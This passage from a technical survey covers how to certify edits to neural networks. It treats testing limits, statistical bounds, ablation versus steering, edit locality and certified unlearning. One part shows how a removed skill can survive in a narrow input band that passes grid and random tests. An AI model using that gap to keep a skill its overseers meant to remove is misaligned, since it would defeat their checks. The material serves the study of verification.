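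They built such a network with two inputs. It passed 40,401 tests on a grid and 300 random tests, and the solver proved that skill B was intact. But the solver also found that skill A survived in a band only 0.0006 wide, which fell between grid points spaced 0.002 apart.

Choosing each test based on earlier results doesn't help. Suppose a fixed procedure approves a network after an edit has removed the skill. The procedure has tried finitely many inputs, so we can add a tall tent in a gap between them. The altered network gives the same answers on those inputs, so the procedure runs the same tests and approves it too. Any such procedure that approves a good edit therefore also approves a bad one. The earlier theorem on guarantees for individual prompts relies on a similar pair of cases that we can't tell apart using the data.

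This argument doesn't apply if the tester can use the inside of the network to prove a limit on how steeply its output changes. The tent in the experiment rises by 0.6 over a distance of 0.0006, a slope of 1,000. If the tester could prove that no slope exceeds 100, an output of −0.3 at a grid point would rule out positive outputs within 0.003 of it, and the grid would cover the whole region. But grids are practical only with very few input coordinates. With just two values for each of the 48 noise coordinates in the solver's transformer experiments, a grid would have about 280 trillion points.

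Some edits also left skill A hidden in networks that nobody had designed to hide it. Among 160 ordinarily trained networks with four or five inputs, three edits passed a full grid, 1,000 random tests and the checks on skill B, yet the solver found inputs where skill A survived. There were no such cases among 160 networks with two or three inputs. This difference could easily be chance, so it is weak evidence that the problem grows with the number of inputs.

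### What random testing can show

For the three natural cases, Uddin and colleagues also drew two million random inputs and found no survivors. This is consistent with the solver's finding that the surviving region is not empty, because the random test only shows, with 95% confidence, that the region takes up at most 1.5 millionths of the input space.

The figure of 1.5 millionths is the exact binomial bound used earlier, which has a simple form when no run fails. Setting the chance of $n$ clean runs, $(1-r)^n$, equal to 5% gives

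$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac3n.$$

The table gives the number of runs a developer needs to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below a given limit. She has to choose the number of runs beforehand.

| Limit on the failure rate | Runs needed if none fails | Runs needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
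| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,400 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about 4.7 million |

The edit must fail much less often than the limit allows to have a good chance of getting through a test without a failure. If its true failure rate is 1 in 20,000, a test of 30,000 runs has only a 22% chance of showing no failures. If the rate is 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%.

Even if testing finds no failures, the edit may still fail on some inputs. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a million requests would produce about 100 failures. The bound also doesn't cover users who search for those inputs.

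Random testing is more useful when rare failures are tolerable, and when people have to judge the output. It works for a model of any size because it only needs the model's replies. A proof is worth the effort when even one failure is too many or someone will search for one, but the developer must be able to describe both the inputs and the correct behaviour exactly. In a steering system, this might be possible for a small network that uses a few measurements to control whether steering is switched on. The proof would cover that decision but not the text the model generates afterwards.

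Proof and sampling can also be combined. Suppose a developer has proved that an edit never fails within a certain region, and 5 of 500 randomly sampled inputs fall outside it. With 95% confidence, at most about 2.1% of all inputs lie outside the region, so the developer can bound the failure rate at about 2.1% without judging any outputs.

### Stopping a test early

The $3/n$ rule no longer holds if a developer keeps checking the results and stops when they look good, because each check is another chance to stop on a lucky result. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) gives bounds that remain valid however often she checks. They apply to the average effect of an intervention on a model's internal activations, measured by a score $Y$ between 0 and 1.

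Asiaee's sharper version uses imaginary bets. For every possible average $m$, a gambler starts with a capital of 1. After each run the capital changes by the factor

$$1 + \lambda_t\,(Y_t - m),$$

where the gambler chooses the bet $\lambda_t$ using only earlier runs. If $m$ is the true average, the expected capital stays at 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%. The developer rules out each $m$ whose capital has reached 20, and she may stop at any time.

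This freedom requires more runs. With the largest bet that Asiaee allows, each run without a failure multiplies the capital against a failure rate $r$ by $1 + r/2$. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 60,000 failure-free runs, twice as many as a fixed-length test needs.

The method can establish average effects in relatively few runs. In one experiment, GPT-2 Small completed sentences in which John gives a drink to Mary. The test corrupted the prompt, restored the activations of 13 attention heads from the original run, and measured how much of the model's preference for "Mary" returned. It took 102 runs to show that the average recovery was at least 90%, and 357 to show that it was at least 95%. A simpler bound that does not account for how little the scores vary needed 1,875 runs to show 90% and had not shown 95% after 2,000.

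The developer may also oversample interventions that seem likely to fail. If she draws 70% of her samples from the original distribution and 30% from these interventions, she can correct for the oversampling with weights of at most 1.43. In Asiaee's experiments this helped find failures, but it could double the number of runs needed to show that an explanation was accurate.

The result depends heavily on which interventions the developer averages over. Asiaee tested whether a compressed digit-recognition network behaved like the original when some of its internal values were swapped. The two networks agreed 98% of the time when a tenth of the values were swapped, but only 56% of the time when half were. For steering, the developer chooses which mix of prompts and strengths to average over.

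### Ablation, steering and damage to other skills

An edit can remove a skill by ablation, which deletes the hidden units responsible for it, or by steering, which adds a vector to their inputs. Uddin and colleagues compare the two exactly for networks with one hidden layer. Let $C$ be the set of units to suppress and $p_j(x)$ the input to unit $j$. If steering subtracts $s$ from each of these inputs, output A becomes

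$$g_A^{\text{steered}}(x) = g_A^{\text{ablated}}(x) + \sum_{j\in C} a_j\,\rho\big(p_j(x)-s\big),$$

where $a_j$ is the weight from unit $j$ to output A. The sum is what steering leaves behind. Once $s$ is larger than every $p_j(x)$, it vanishes and steering does the same as ablation.

At lower strengths, steering can remove a skill and then bring it back. In one of their examples, three units have constant inputs of 1, 2 and 3, and the output is

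$$-1 + 4\rho(1-s) - 4\rho(2-s) + 2\rho(3-s).$$

This equals 1 without steering, −1 at strength 1, 1 again at strength 2 and −1 at strength 3. The second unit had been reducing the skill, and stronger steering turns it off before it turns off the third. So the loss need not be monotone, even in a network this small.

Steering with a difference-of-means vector also affects skill B, because the vector changes units that both skills use. For a given input, output B shifts in proportion to the steering strength until some unit switches on or off. In one toy network, the certified radius of skill B fell from 0.0996 to 0.0908 at strength 4 and to 0.0656 at strength 16, and stronger steering eventually broke the skill. In the transformer with threshold gates, no strength removed skill A while preserving skill B.

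Uddin and colleagues conclude that ablation can be free of side effects while steering trades one skill against the other, but in their results, the choice of units seems to matter more than the type of edit. In the toy networks, steering the same units as the ablation left skill B unharmed. In the transformer, ablation reduced skill B's radius by almost two thirds.

### Can an edit be both local and general?

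Editing a model without side effects is easy when the units being changed serve no other purpose. This is probably rare in large language models, because they appear to represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap. In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) argues that no edit to such a model can be both fully general (working wherever the edited feature appears) and fully local (leaving everything else unchanged).

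Let the unit vectors $w_1, \dots, w_n$ represent $n$ features in $d$ dimensions, with $n > d$. To change a layer's output for feature $i$ from $v$ to $v'$, the simplest edit adds $(v'-v)\,w_i^\top$ to the weights. This also changes the output for every other feature $j$ by

$$(v'-v)\,(w_i^\top w_j),$$

which is zero only if the two vectors are at right angles. Guo assumes that no overlap $w_i^\top w_j$ is larger than $c/\sqrt d$, with $c$ about 1.1 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. That makes the largest overlap about 1.7%. From this Guo derives a minimum average disturbance of

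$$\frac{c}{\sqrt d}\left(1-\frac dn\right)\|v'-v\|$$

for any fully general edit, and a budget of about 13 edits before the total disturbance exceeds a set tolerance.

The assumption does not support this conclusion because it gives an upper bound on the overlaps, not a lower bound. One feature could be at right angles to all the others, and the simplest edit would then change that feature alone. However, the average squared overlap among all pairs of features is at least $(n-d)/(d(n-1))$, so some features must overlap.

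The budget of 13 edits also assumes that the disturbances from successive edits all point in the same direction. If they pointed in random directions, the total would grow only with the square root of the number of edits, and the same tolerance would allow about 169 edits.

Experiments do not show a hard limit near 13 either. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) reports tens of thousands of successive edits, using a method that makes editing facts one at a time equivalent to editing them all together. This equivalence holds only for edits to a single layer, or to several layers with independent targets.

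There seems to be a trade-off, though. *KLOD* (2026) tested several methods with 3,000 successive edits. Its own method preserved unrelated facts best and still made most of the requested changes, but its preservation score on one benchmark was only 44.75 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama and 29.45 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen. The improvement over other methods also came with some loss of generality.

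An existing method called AlphaEdit offers an exact guarantee of locality for chosen facts. A layer looks up each fact by a vector called its key. AlphaEdit allows only changes $\Delta W$ to the weights that satisfy

$$\Delta W\,k = 0$$

for the key $k$ of every fact to be preserved, so the layer's output for those keys stays the same. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) points out that the method has to estimate the permitted changes from a finite sample of keys, so in practice some disturbance leaks through. More keys do not fully solve the problem. If the keys together span every dimension, the only change that satisfies the condition is no change at all.

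### Certificates for other properties of an edit

Some certificates for edited models concern neither the success nor the average effect of the edit. Andric (2025), in *BlockCert*, bounds how far a model's activations move when one replaces or edits its blocks, the layers of a transformer. If block $i$ adds an error of at most $\varepsilon_i$ and can magnify an incoming error by at most a factor $L_i$, the total error at the end satisfies

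$$\|\hat F(x) - F(x)\| \le \sum_i \varepsilon_i \prod_{j>i} L_j.$$

This bound is a theorem, but it is almost useless for real models. For five of the 22 blocks of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the proven factors $L_i$ lie between 160,000 and 600,000. If the other blocks are similar, the bound allows the first block's error to grow by a factor of more than $10^{100}$. The largest error Andric measured was about 2. In practice, the certificates therefore record errors on a fixed set of prompts, and Andric states that they give no guarantee for other inputs.

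A limit on this movement, like a bound on a probe score, doesn't determine what the model will do. In one of Andric's experiments, reducing the output of part of a block to a third of its size moved the final activations by up to 42. TinyLlama then refused 3 of 12 harmful requests instead of none, and its answers to harmless requests were unaffected. The exact paired test used earlier for MERA gives a p-value of 12.5% for three improvements and no losses, so this gain could be chance. Uddin and colleagues note that a large movement can leave a skill intact, while a small movement can damage other skills.

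Certified unlearning concerns what the model has learned from particular training data. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, compare the unlearned model $U$ with a model $V$ from a procedure that never saw the deleted data. For every set $S$ of possible weights, they require

$$\mathbb{P}(U \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{P}(V \in S) + \delta,$$

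and the same with $U$ and $V$ exchanged. In their experiments $\varepsilon$ is 1 and $\delta$ is 0.00001. Apart from that tiny allowance, no outcome can be more than 2.7 times as likely for one model as for the other.

One version of Koloskova and colleagues' method first shrinks the weights to a limited size. It then trains on the remaining data, limiting the size of each update and adding random noise, which gradually hides the influence of the deleted examples. Ordinary training afterwards repairs most of the damage. A 20,000-parameter image classifier that had to forget a tenth of its training data regained 50% accuracy in 23 passes through the data, compared with 30 for training from scratch. Koloskova and colleagues acknowledge that the noise makes the method hard to scale to very large models.

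This guarantee suits a person who wants a company to remove her data. It does not ensure that the model loses a skill, because a model trained without the deleted examples may learn the same skill from the rest. If a developer deletes one chemistry textbook and a hundred others remain, even perfect unlearning leaves a model that can answer chemistry questions.
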